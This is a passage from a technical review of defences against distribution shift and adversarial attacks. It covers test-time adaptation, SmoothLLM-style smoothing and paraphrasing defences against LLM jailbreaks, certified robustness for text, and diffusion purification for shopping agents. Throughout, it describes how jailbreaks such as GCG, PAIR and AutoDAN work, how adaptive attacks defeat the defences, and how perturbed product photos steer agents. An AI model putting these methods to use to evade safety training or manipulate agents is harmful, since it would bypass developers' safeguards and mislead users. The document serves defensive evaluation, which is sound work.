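On large, shuffled batches of images with the same corruption, Tent scores 8 to 11 points higher than DDA. If a camera sends one image at a time, or hundreds of pictures of the same object in a row, Tent does worse than no adaptation. DDA processes each image separately, so order and batch size don't affect its results.

Adapting a model's weights also works where diffusion fails. In *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) adapted ResNet-50 to one corruption at a time in five passes over the test images. Accuracy on fog rose from 24.4% to 63.5%. They then put a small trainable network in front of the classifier and adapted both together. The added network raised accuracy by another 20 points on impulse noise and 4 on low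 contrast, but by almost nothing on defocus blur. Adapting to clean images lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

Newer methods have weakened the case that only input adaptation can handle single images. OriTTA, introduced in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), uses the trained classifier to work out in advance a fixed point where the features of each class should lie, then moves selected features towards these points. It also keeps one recent image per predicted class and restores the original weights if the classifier assigns more than a quarter of these stored images to one class.

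On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one image at a time, OriTTA reached 49.6% with a ResNet-50 on shuffled images and 49.0% on images sorted by class. Only part of the difference from DDA's 29.7% comes from the adaptation method, because this ResNet-50 uses a kind of normalisation better suited to single images than the one in Gao and colleagues' test. When the fifteen corruptions followed one another without a planned reset, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 40.8% on shuffled images and 42.0% on sorted ones. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was more stable, scoring 62–66% in all four conditions.

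Hwang and colleagues also ran seven methods 100 times each on shuffled foggy images. Tent fell below 5% accuracy every time, and three methods from 2024 to 2026 each did so in 33 to 66 runs. OriTTA never did, and averaged 59.0%. But its tests cover only artificial corruptions, not renditions or sketches.

Scores on those sets are hard to compare across papers. *DOME* (2026) reports 68.7% on ImageNet-R and 53.9% on ImageNet-Sketch for another method that adapts during use. GDA reaches 76.5% and 55.5% with CLIP as the classifier, but CLIP alone scores 72.7% and 50.7%. A method's gain over the same unadapted classifier is more informative than its raw score.

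Changing the image usually takes longer than adapting the classifier. For a single image on the same graphics card, Gao and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for MEMO, 13.5 for DDA and 31.7 for DiffPure. With a faster sampler, DDA took 2.4 seconds, but its accuracy with ResNet-50 fell to 27.0%. Tsai and colleagues report 3.5 seconds for GDA. The advantage of changing the image is that the owner can leave the classifier alone and doesn't have to keep track of adapted versions.

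Some methods give up that advantage to gain accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes SDA, which, before deployment, fine-tunes the classifier on images generated by diffusion, because rebuilt images still differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on.

### A test plan

Before testing, a developer should fix the noise level, guidance weights and number of steps, using only clean images and the four extra corruptions of ImageNet-C. Mummadi and colleagues tuned their method on only those extra corruptions. The choice of settings can matter a great deal. For DDA with ResNet-50, the best of the three values of D that Gao and colleagues tried is 2 for shot noise and 8 for glass blur. The same rule applies to training data. Tsai and colleagues partly followed it by excluding ImageNet-C's corruptions from the random changes they used for marginal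 entropy.

The developer should then run the system with and without the defence on the same images, for all fifteen corruptions at all five severities, and report each corruption separately. A buyer of traffic cameras couldn't tell from an average that DDA helps a great deal with noise and not at all with fog.

Accuracy on clean images belongs in the same table as accuracy on corrupted ones. DDA lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 3 points on clean images and raises it by 11 at severity 5, so by the break-even formula it improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the images are that badly corrupted. DiffPure lowers average accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so it would not help on any mixture of the two.

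The next tests, with the settings still fixed, use ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. A method that adapts weights also needs tests on single images, images sorted by class and mixed corruptions, with enough repeat runs to reveal occasional collapses. If the system may face attackers, it needs a separate test that attacks the preprocessing and the model together.

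## Smoothing the input of a language model

Pixel values can change a little at a time, but an edit to a text adds, removes or replaces whole characters or words, and a single edit can change the meaning. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Replacing this word with "polite" can change whether a language model classifies the sentence as positive. They treat the new classification as an error, but "polite" is weaker praise, so a human reader might also judge the sentence differently.

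The outputs are also harder to score, because a chatbot can comply with a request or refuse it in many ways, whereas an image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes. Testers therefore need a judge, a rule or second model that labels each response as a successful or failed attack.

Researchers smooth text for three purposes. One is to keep a classifier's answer stable when someone swaps words. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, report that BERT, a small language model, classified 91.5% of film-review sentences correctly, but only 6.6% under an attack that changes words. Another purpose is to keep a chatbot's answers stable when a user makes typos or rewords a question, usually with no attacker involved. (The small gains on GSM8K from training with learned noise are no evidence of this, since nobody altered the questions.)

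Most recent methods aim to make chatbots refuse harmful requests despite jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker doesn't need to hide the changes to the prompt, and Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the added text may be longer than the request. Defences that assume the attacker makes only small changes are therefore a poor fit for jailbreaks.

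### SmoothLLM

Some jailbreaks add a string of nonsense to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile: randomly changing a tenth of their characters could reduce the attack's success from 98% to below 1%. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, and randomly insert or replace characters in each, up to a share q of its length.
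2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Let a judge label each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote, counting a tie as "no jailbreak".
5. Return one of the responses that agree with the vote.

Let a be the chance that one edited copy defeats the attack. The edits are independent, so the number of copies that defeat it follows a binomial distribution. The defence succeeds if at least half of them do:

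success probability = Σ C(N,t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

C(N,t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For a = 0.8 and N = 5, the chances that the attack fails on exactly three, four and five copies are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the defence succeeds with probability 0.94.

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If a is 0.4, five copies succeed with probability 0.32, which is worse than a single copy. The rule for ties also matters. If a tie counts as a success, two copies with a = 0.8 fail only when both fail, so they succeed with probability 0.96, slightly more often than five copies. This helps explain why Robey and colleagues got good results with N = 2. Replacing 10% of the characters reduced attack success from 98% to 13.9% on the chatbot Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

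With more than six edited copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds nonsense strings, to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that produces readable prose, on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence needs N answers instead of one, and the edits also reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and N = 20, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2.

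Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids the drop in performance on an instruction-following test. If the vote finds no jailbreak, the system returns the model's response to the original prompt. But the vote also finds no jailbreak when the edits have disrupted an attack, and the system would then answer the original prompt with the attack intact. They report that the variant is about as robust as the original defence, so their program presumably follows a different rule from the one they describe.

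### Does an attack fail after k edits?

To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the nonsense string change. Suppose that a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the string, and that the defence changes 24. On average, ten of the changes fall in the string. The chance that exactly i of them do is

C(100,i) · C(140,24 − i) / C(240,24).

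For k = 6, adding up these chances from i = 6 gives a ≈ 0.98.

Unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem for Gaussian smoothing, SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how the attack behaves, so it doesn't cover an attack that still works after k characters are changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion parameters. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some k. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

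attack success = 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which gives 4.4% at k = 6. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, a is at least 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93, and the binomial formula gives a success probability above 98% for three copies and above 99.99% for ten.

The figure for ten copies is less reliable than the figure for one copy, because the formula needs the value of a for each attack prompt and the fitted curve gives only an average over many prompts. An ε of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of random edits, in which case voting stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 5% of attacks survive almost any edit, and those would get through however many copies the defender makes. A tester could distinguish these cases by editing each attack prompt many times and reporting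 its value of a. Both versions of the guarantee also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

### Judges and attack success

For jailbreaks, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, according to the judge. The simplest judge searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Robey and colleagues noticed that the model often replied to heavily edited prompts by saying that the question made no sense, and that several common judges count this reply as a jailbreak. With few copies, more editing therefore sometimes appeared to raise the attack success rate.

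Other researchers use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but its verdicts can differ from the labels in a benchmark. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, gave Llama-Guard-3, a model trained to detect harmful content, the records of 54 failed jailbreak attempts. It flagged 36 of them as successful. The prompts contained harmful requests, which may explain some of these flags.

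Results from different studies aren't directly comparable, partly for this reason and partly because the studies used different model sizes and attack prompts. For SmoothLLM on Vicuna, four studies report attack success rates between 0% and 8.6% for GCG when characters are swapped, and three of them report between 46% and 66% for PAIR.

The judge can be attacked through the text it reads. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, October 2026) reports that attacks on Gemma-3-4B as a judge succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and that a majority vote among seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. The usual argument for such a committee has the same form as SmoothLLM's formula, with models in place of copies of a prompt. It requires that the models err independently and that each is right more than half the time. Gemma-3-4B doesn't meet the second condition,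 and Maloyan attributes the gain to the variety of models, which is missing when copies of a prompt are given to a single model.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Paraphrasing is the closest text equivalent of an image purifier. A second model rewrites the prompt, ideally keeping the request but removing the adversarial string. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this with ChatGPT as the paraphraser. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

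| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing the prompt removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without an attack. Cleaning a prompt can restore a refusal only if the model would have refused the clean request.

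The defence takes one extra model call and comes with no guarantee. It lowered performance on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to general instructions, by about 10–15%.

Retokenisation is a milder change that randomly splits some tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads, into smaller ones. For example, it might split "studying" into "study" and "ing". This needs no extra model call, but it makes the input longer. At the best setting, it lowered attack success on Vicuna and Guanaco but not on Falcon. The AlpacaEval score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

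Retokenisation can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests that contain no attack. This is probably because developers train models to refuse harmful requests that are tokenised normally, and this training doesn't fully carry over to unusual tokens.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' defence, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a model that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. Against text added at the end of a request, it works as follows:

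1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase another, until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any version as harmful.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence rejects every such attack on a request that the filter recognises as harmful. Like Salman and colleagues' vote over image strips, it covers every possible position of the attack instead of a random sample. But it rejects a request if the filter flags even one version, rather than taking a vote.

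The share of harmful requests with a guarantee equals the filter's accuracy on harmful requests without an attack. This was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned for the purpose. The DistilBERT figure comes from only 120 requests, so the true failure rate could still be about 2.5%. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker only adds tokens, so it doesn't cover attacks that reword the request.

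Checking becomes expensive if the attacker can add tokens in other places. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the defence needs this many filter calls:

| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens erased | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | More than 10²⁰ |

Each call to the filter can also wrongly reject a harmless prompt. If each call had an independent 1% chance of doing so, 21 calls would reject 19% of harmless prompts. But the versions of a prompt are very similar, so the errors tend to coincide. Kumar and colleagues report that the defence accepted 97–98% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Later studies found a much larger loss on ordinary instructions.

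### Rewording each copy

SemanticSmooth follows the same steps as SmoothLLM but rewords each copy of the prompt instead of scrambling its characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses seven changes: correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small network learns which change suits which prompt. It tends to choose summarising or reformatting for attacks, and correcting the spelling or changing the tense for harmless prompts.

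The table shows their results for Vicuna-13B. AutoDAN is another attack that produces readable prompts. The last two columns measure how well the model follows ordinary instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| Paraphrasing by a second model | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
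| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| SemanticSmooth, summarising only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

SemanticSmooth with the learned choice loses far less performance on ordinary instructions than any other defence in the table, and only erase-and-check stops more of the readable attacks. Ji and colleagues trained the network on other prompts from GCG, PAIR and InstructionFollow, so AutoDAN and AlpacaEval are the fairer tests. Compared with summarising alone, learning the choice lowered AutoDAN's success rate by only two points but raised the AlpacaEval score by 21. The network's main benefit is that it leaves harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

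The loss was larger on Llama-2-7B, where the InstructionFollow score fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. On that model, SemanticSmooth reduced the success rate of GCG from 92% to 0% and that of PAIR from 86% to 24%. On GPT-3.5, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 92% to 28% and lowered the InstructionFollow score by 2.1 points.

Each copy takes one model call to reword, one to answer and one to judge, so N copies take 3N calls. Ji and colleagues offer no guarantee of robustness. Each attack success rate comes from only 50 requests, so the 26% for AutoDAN has a confidence interval of about ±12 points. The figures in the table also come from attacks that weren't designed with the defence in mind. Published defences have often done worse against attacks adapted to them. In one case, adapting AutoDAN raised its success rate against erase-and-check from 2% to 60%.

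### Disrupt and rectify

Denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) applies this idea to text. The method randomly edits characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven changes. If the model answers most of the repaired copies, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise, it returns one of the refusals.

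The table shows attack success and accuracy on ordinary instructions before and after applying the defence, using a learned choice of repair. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several strategies.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2% → 0% | 98% → 20% | 80% → 38% | 38.1% → 36.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4% → 0% | 12% → 2% | 31% → 1% | 36.6% → 33.6% |
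| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% → 1.0% | 32% → 10% | 60% → 38% | 61.6% → 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 56% → 12% | 64% → 31% | 63.2% → 61.2% |

The method did slightly better than SemanticSmooth in nearly every comparison. Against PAIR, it led by 2 percentage points on Vicuna and 12 on GPT-3.5. The percentages for PAIR are all even, which suggests a test of 50 requests, so these leads would be one request and six. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of how the defences compare than of how well they would protect a current chatbot.

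With ten copies, the defence took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single copy. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and still kept GCG's success rate on Llama 2 at or below 1%.

The guarantee in the title is a theorem about voting. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability a, the vote leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

a ≥ ½ + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, this requires a ≥ 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula requires only a ≈ 0.70. For the faster setting, which uses two copies, the theorem would require a probability above 1, so it gives no guarantee at ε = 0.05.

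The theorem also doesn't show that a is large enough. Lin and colleagues write that a grows at least in proportion to the amount of editing, at a rate they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, so it doesn't guarantee that a grows at all. The claim that more editing leads to more refusals is therefore an assumption, supported only by the experiments.

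### Noise on token embeddings

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Unlike words, embeddings can change by small amounts. Hase and colleagues' defence, RESTA, makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds random noise to each. At every step, the model predicts the next token of the answer from each copy, and RESTA picks the most common prediction. After 20 tokens, the noise stops and the model continues from the unaltered prompt and the answer so far. The idea is that an answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

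The table gives attack success and two measures of how well the model follows ordinary instructions. Without a defence, Vicuna scores 61.5% on AlpacaEval and 47.0% on IFEval, and Llama 2 scores 51.0% and 38.3%.

| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA | AlpacaEval with RESTA | IFEval with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 94% | 7% | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 84.1% | 65.8% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
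| Vicuna-13B, PAIR, weaker noise | 84.1% | 65.8% | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| Vicuna-13B, random search | 96% | 68% | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, random search | 69% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | 36.8% |

SmoothLLM lowered Vicuna's scores to 27.8% and 24.0%, so RESTA did better on both robustness and ordinary tasks. But the kind and strength of RESTA's noise differ between rows of the table, whereas a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose one setting for every attack.

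RESTA needs no judge and less computation than most voting methods. For a 150-token answer, RESTA generates 330 tokens, while SmoothLLM with ten copies generates about 1,500. Both also process the prompt several times, which adds computation. RESTA requires access to the model's embeddings, so customers who can only send text to a company's model can't use it.

Hase and colleagues give no guarantee. With Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, the theorem for images would apply to the vote on each token. But at the usual 99.9% confidence, ten unanimous votes only show that the winning token's true share of the vote is above 50.1%, which gives a certified radius of about 0.003 times the noise level. A much larger radius would still not cover added tokens, because they change the number of embeddings.

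### Certificates for changed words

Classification allows stronger guarantees, because the classes are fixed and a program can check the vote without a judge. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words with synonyms from a list, classifies many versions of the text and takes a vote. If the vote is clear enough, no combination of the listed synonyms can change the result. The method treats the model as a black box, so it works for BERT and other pretrained models. *Text-CRS* (2023) refines this by choosing closer synonyms more often. Neither method's guarantee covers synonyms missing from its list.

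*CluCERT* certifies the number of words an attacker may change. It masks some of the words, fills the gaps with similar words and takes a vote over many versions. Suppose that a text has n words, that s of them stay unmasked and that the attacker changes d. The chance that at least one changed word stays unmasked is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

The certificate holds if the winning class leads by more than 2γΔ, where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how stable the filled-in text is. In a ten-word sentence with two words left unmasked, a vote of 95% to 5% gives a lead of 0.90. If γ is 1, the threshold 2γΔ is 0.76 for two changed words and 1.07 for three, so the certificate covers up to two changed words.

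This argument works when the gaps stay empty, because hiding all the changed words makes the two sentences identical. But CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so a hidden change can still affect the text. The certificate therefore also depends on γ accounting for that effect. It covers only a shortened text, made of the words that a language model rates as important, and an attacker's edit might change which words the model keeps.

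Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, certify an edit distance, meaning the number of tokens that an attacker may insert, delete or replace. They take a vote over copies with randomly deleted tokens. Deletion is enough to cover all three kinds of edit, because two similar texts can become identical once the differing tokens are gone. If each token disappears with probability ψ and the attacker replaces r tokens, the winning class keeps a probability of at least

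p − (1 − ψʳ),

where p is its probability for the original text. With ψ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, this stays above one half for up to five replaced tokens. The classifier must then still recognise the topic or sentiment when nine tenths of the text is missing. Long texts tolerate this better than short ones, so AdaptDel adjusts the deletion rate to the length.

Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this corresponds to only about five more replacements, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million.

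These certificates depend on random samples and apply to the vote instead of the original model. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids both limitations by computing the certified distance in a single pass through the classifier.

### Stable answers and average stability

For open-ended answers, Maloyan proposes measuring average stability by comparing the model's probabilities for each next token before and after a small change to the input. The measure suits typos, but two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so a low score doesn't always indicate a worse answer.

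For systems that choose from fixed options, Maloyan uses the average probability, R, that a small change to the input leaves the decision the same, and proves in the thesis that vulnerability to "localised" attacks is at most 1 − R. This result depends on which attacks count as localised. If, for every input, one small change in a thousand alters the decision, R is 0.999, but an attacker who can search for that change succeeds every time.

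### Edit distance and rewording

Voting, cleaning noisy copies and checking every possible position all carry over from images to text, but the perturbation budget carries over less well. Nearly every image within 8/255 of a photograph shows the same object, so a classifier should give the same answer for all of them. Edit distance is less closely related to meaning. "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" differ by one word and give opposite instructions, while "How do I reset my password?" and "I can't log in because I've forgotten my code" ask for much the same help but share few words.

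A certificate for five edits guarantees the same answer for the two sentences about tablets, which may need different answers, but not for the two about passwords. Increasing the certified distance doesn't solve this, because it would include more sentences with different meanings before it reached most rewordings.

To test stability under rewording, an evaluator has to collect reworded versions of each question, ask people whether the meaning is the same, and count how often the model's answer changes. The result applies only to the kinds of rewording tested. For harmful requests, the evaluator should also include harmless prompts with similar wording, since a defence that refuses every prompt would otherwise get a perfect score.

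## A complete evaluation: cleaning what a vision-language agent sees

A vision-language agent looks at a screenshot or photograph and acts on what it sees, for example by choosing a product in an online shop. Sellers upload the product photos, so a dishonest seller can try to steer the agent by perturbing a photo. Seip and Hein (2026) built such an attack, PRAC, in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*. When four open models chose among five products, altering one photo within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raised the attacker's average selection rate from 20.7% to 83.7%.

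A seller can't control the photo's position or the competing products, so PRAC increases the share of the agent's attention that goes to the photo, averaged over the five positions and many sets of competitors, rather than aiming for a particular answer. The attacker needs the weights of the model or of the open model it was fine-tuned from. Altered photos had little effect on two commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite.

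JPEG compression at quality 75 cut PRAC's success on the model Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, about chance level. When Seip and Hein optimised the photo through a differentiable version of JPEG, success rose to 53.3%. Average success across the four models rose from 22.6% to 41.3%, so compression still blocked about two thirds of the attack's effect. They did not test a diffusion purifier, which they considered too slow for an agent.

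*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) runs that test with a protocol called AgenticPure. Its agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B and has two tasks. In the first, it sees a 960-by-540-pixel shop page with five product cards and picks the product named in the search box. The attacker alters the photo on one wrong card by up to 64/255 per pixel value, and succeeds if the agent picks that card. The change is visible, but two people recognised altered products at least as well as clean ones. In the second task, the agent answers TextVQA questions about text in photographs, and the attacker may change the whole image by up to 8/255.

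### Three ways to choose the noise

The three diffusion purifiers in the study differ in how they set the amount of noise, measured as a fraction of the diffusion model's full range.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, reasoned that a perturbation does most harm where the classifier's activations are strongest. Their purifier, DC, marks those areas with a mask and adds noise to them at a level of 0.4, and to the rest of the image at 0.2. It first denoises only the masked areas, from 0.4 down to 0.2, while refilling the rest with noisy copies of the original pixels. It then denoises the whole image. On ImageNet at 8/255, DC kept 60.1% accuracy under attack and 74.5% on clean images. DiffPure with a uniform noise level of 0.2 had about the same clean accuracy (74.0%) but kept only 40.6% under attack.

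SSNI sets each image's noise level with an S-shaped function of the size of the diffusion model's score, so images with larger scores get more noise. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the size of the score grew steadily with attack strength on CIFAR-10, up to 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, adding SSNI to DiffPure raised accuracy under attack from 30.3% to 33.7%.

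*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, which adds noise to an image in small steps until an image encoder's output hardly changes from one step to the next, then denoises the image. Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise restores the right class, but they assume that the classifier favours that class at every noise level, even one that leaves almost nothing of the picture. In their tests, purifying clean images lowered the accuracy of LLaVA, a vision-language model, on TextVQA from 37.1% to 20.9% with DiffPure and to 28.3% with DiffCAP.

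### Step 1: clean cost and resolution

The diffusion model in the study works on images of 256 by 256 pixels. The usual practice is to resize the input to fit, but on a shop page this shrinks a product photo from 176 by 176 pixels to about 47 by 83, and small text degrades even more. The alternative is to cut the input into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, purify each tile at full resolution and blend the edges.

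The table gives the drop in performance on clean inputs, in percentage points, for 250 text questions and 200 shop pages. Four-step DC uses four passes of the diffusion model instead of the original 200.

| Purifier | Clean cost, text | Clean cost, shop | Seconds per draw, shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step DC, resized | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 |
| Four-step DC, tiles | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| 200-step DC, tiles | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 |
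| SSNI, tiles | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Resizing does far more damage than purification itself. On 1,000 new text questions, the resized version of four-step DC lowered the score by 41.5 points, while the tiled version lowered it by 5.9 points.

The researchers also checked their copies of the purifiers against published results. DiffCAP matched closely on clean images and under attack. For DC and SSNI, they compared only clean accuracy. DC scored 69.5% on 256 ImageNet images, against a published 74.5%. The published figure is just inside the 95% interval for the measured score, so this is a fairly weak check.

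### How combining draws changes the cost

A purifier produces random versions of an image, and a letter may become unreadable in some of them. The tiled four-step DC lowers the agent's score on text by 10.8 points if the agent reads a single purified image. If the agent reads 20 versions and gives the most common answer, the drop is 4.0 points, because the misreadings differ between versions while the right answer recurs.

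The rule for combining draws also explains why 200-step DC seems worse on text than the four-step version. The 200-step version's 11.4 points are an average over single draws. When the same rule is used for both, they differ by only 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.6. The resized version was already scored by a vote over eight draws, so switching to voting can't improve its result.

Voting over 20 draws of a text photograph takes about 28 seconds on an H100 graphics card, at 1.4 seconds per draw, not counting the agent's own computation. On shop pages, four-step DC needs only four draws, which take about 4 seconds. The agent averages its scores for each of the five products over the four purified pages and picks the product with the highest average. Doing the same with 200-step DC would take three minutes per page.

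For each purifier and task, the researchers chose the rule that gave the highest clean accuracy on the development inputs. This makes the drop in clean accuracy look slightly too small, which may partly explain why the drop on new questions was 5.9 points instead of 4.0.

### Step 2: unaware attacks at matched clean cost

The researchers used the undefended model to compute eight perturbations for each of 60 shop pages. Five were broad, smooth patterns, and the other three were optimised to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because websites process uploaded photos. The researchers then scored each defence on whichever perturbation degraded it most.

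For each type of low-compute filter, the evaluation used the strongest setting that lowered clean accuracy no more than four-step DC did. The last column shows results on 273 new pages where the undefended agent had answered correctly.

| Defence | Clean cost | Accuracy under attack | New pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 3.0 | 36.7% | 39.2% |
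| Gaussian noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0% | 42.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% | – |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 39.2% |

Four-step DC scores 47.5 points higher than the best matched filter. Even JPEG at quality 10, which loses more than twice as much clean accuracy, scores well below it. The lead is similar on the new pages, which use different product classes. Against the three hardened perturbations alone, four-step DC scored 85.0%, lower than against all eight. A larger set of attacks can't be easier to withstand, so this difference probably comes from the purifier's random noise.

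Four-step DC's lead over the best matched filter is smaller when the shop itself processes the photo. After the researchers halved the photo's resolution, compressed it at quality 75 and enlarged it again, DC scored 90.8% and the filter 68.3%. This processing cut the number of pages on which the smooth patterns steered the undefended agent from 41 of 60 to two, but the hardened perturbations still worked on 31.

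JPEG results depend as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of defence. Under PRAC at 8/255, the JPEG and blur settings that Seip and Hein tested kept 95.0–96.7% accuracy on these shop pages. Under the hardened perturbations, which are also much larger, the same settings kept 28.3–31.7%.

On text, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against perturbations hardened for qualities of 60 and above. Adding one perturbation hardened for qualities down to 10 lowered this to 57.1%. The attacker still didn't know the defence, but had prepared for a range of qualities that included 20. With that perturbation included, accuracy on the same images was 87.6% with four-step DC, 84.7% with SSNI, 60.6% with DiffCAP and 22.8% with no defence.

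### Step 3: attacks through the purifier

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and the whole page, including the competing products. For purifiers, the attack computes the exact gradient through every tile and denoising step, averaged over two random draws per step. It uses BPDA only for JPEG, where a simple differentiable approximation works well enough.

Fu and colleagues had used BPDA to attack DiffCAP. LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA was 24.3% under this attack and 22.7% under one that ignored the defence, which suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. When the attack used exact gradients, accuracy on 20 shop pages fell from 25% to 10% with DiffCAP and from 45% to 30% with SSNI.

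The attack ran for 60 steps against the other defences on all 60 pages. The stronger version of four-step DC uses a noise level of 0.3 instead of 0.2 outside the mask.

| Defence | Clean cost | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 45.0–70.0% |
| Four-step DC, stronger | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 70.8–90.0% |
| Uniform noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 38.3–63.3% |
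| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 1.7–16.7% |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 5.0–20.0% |

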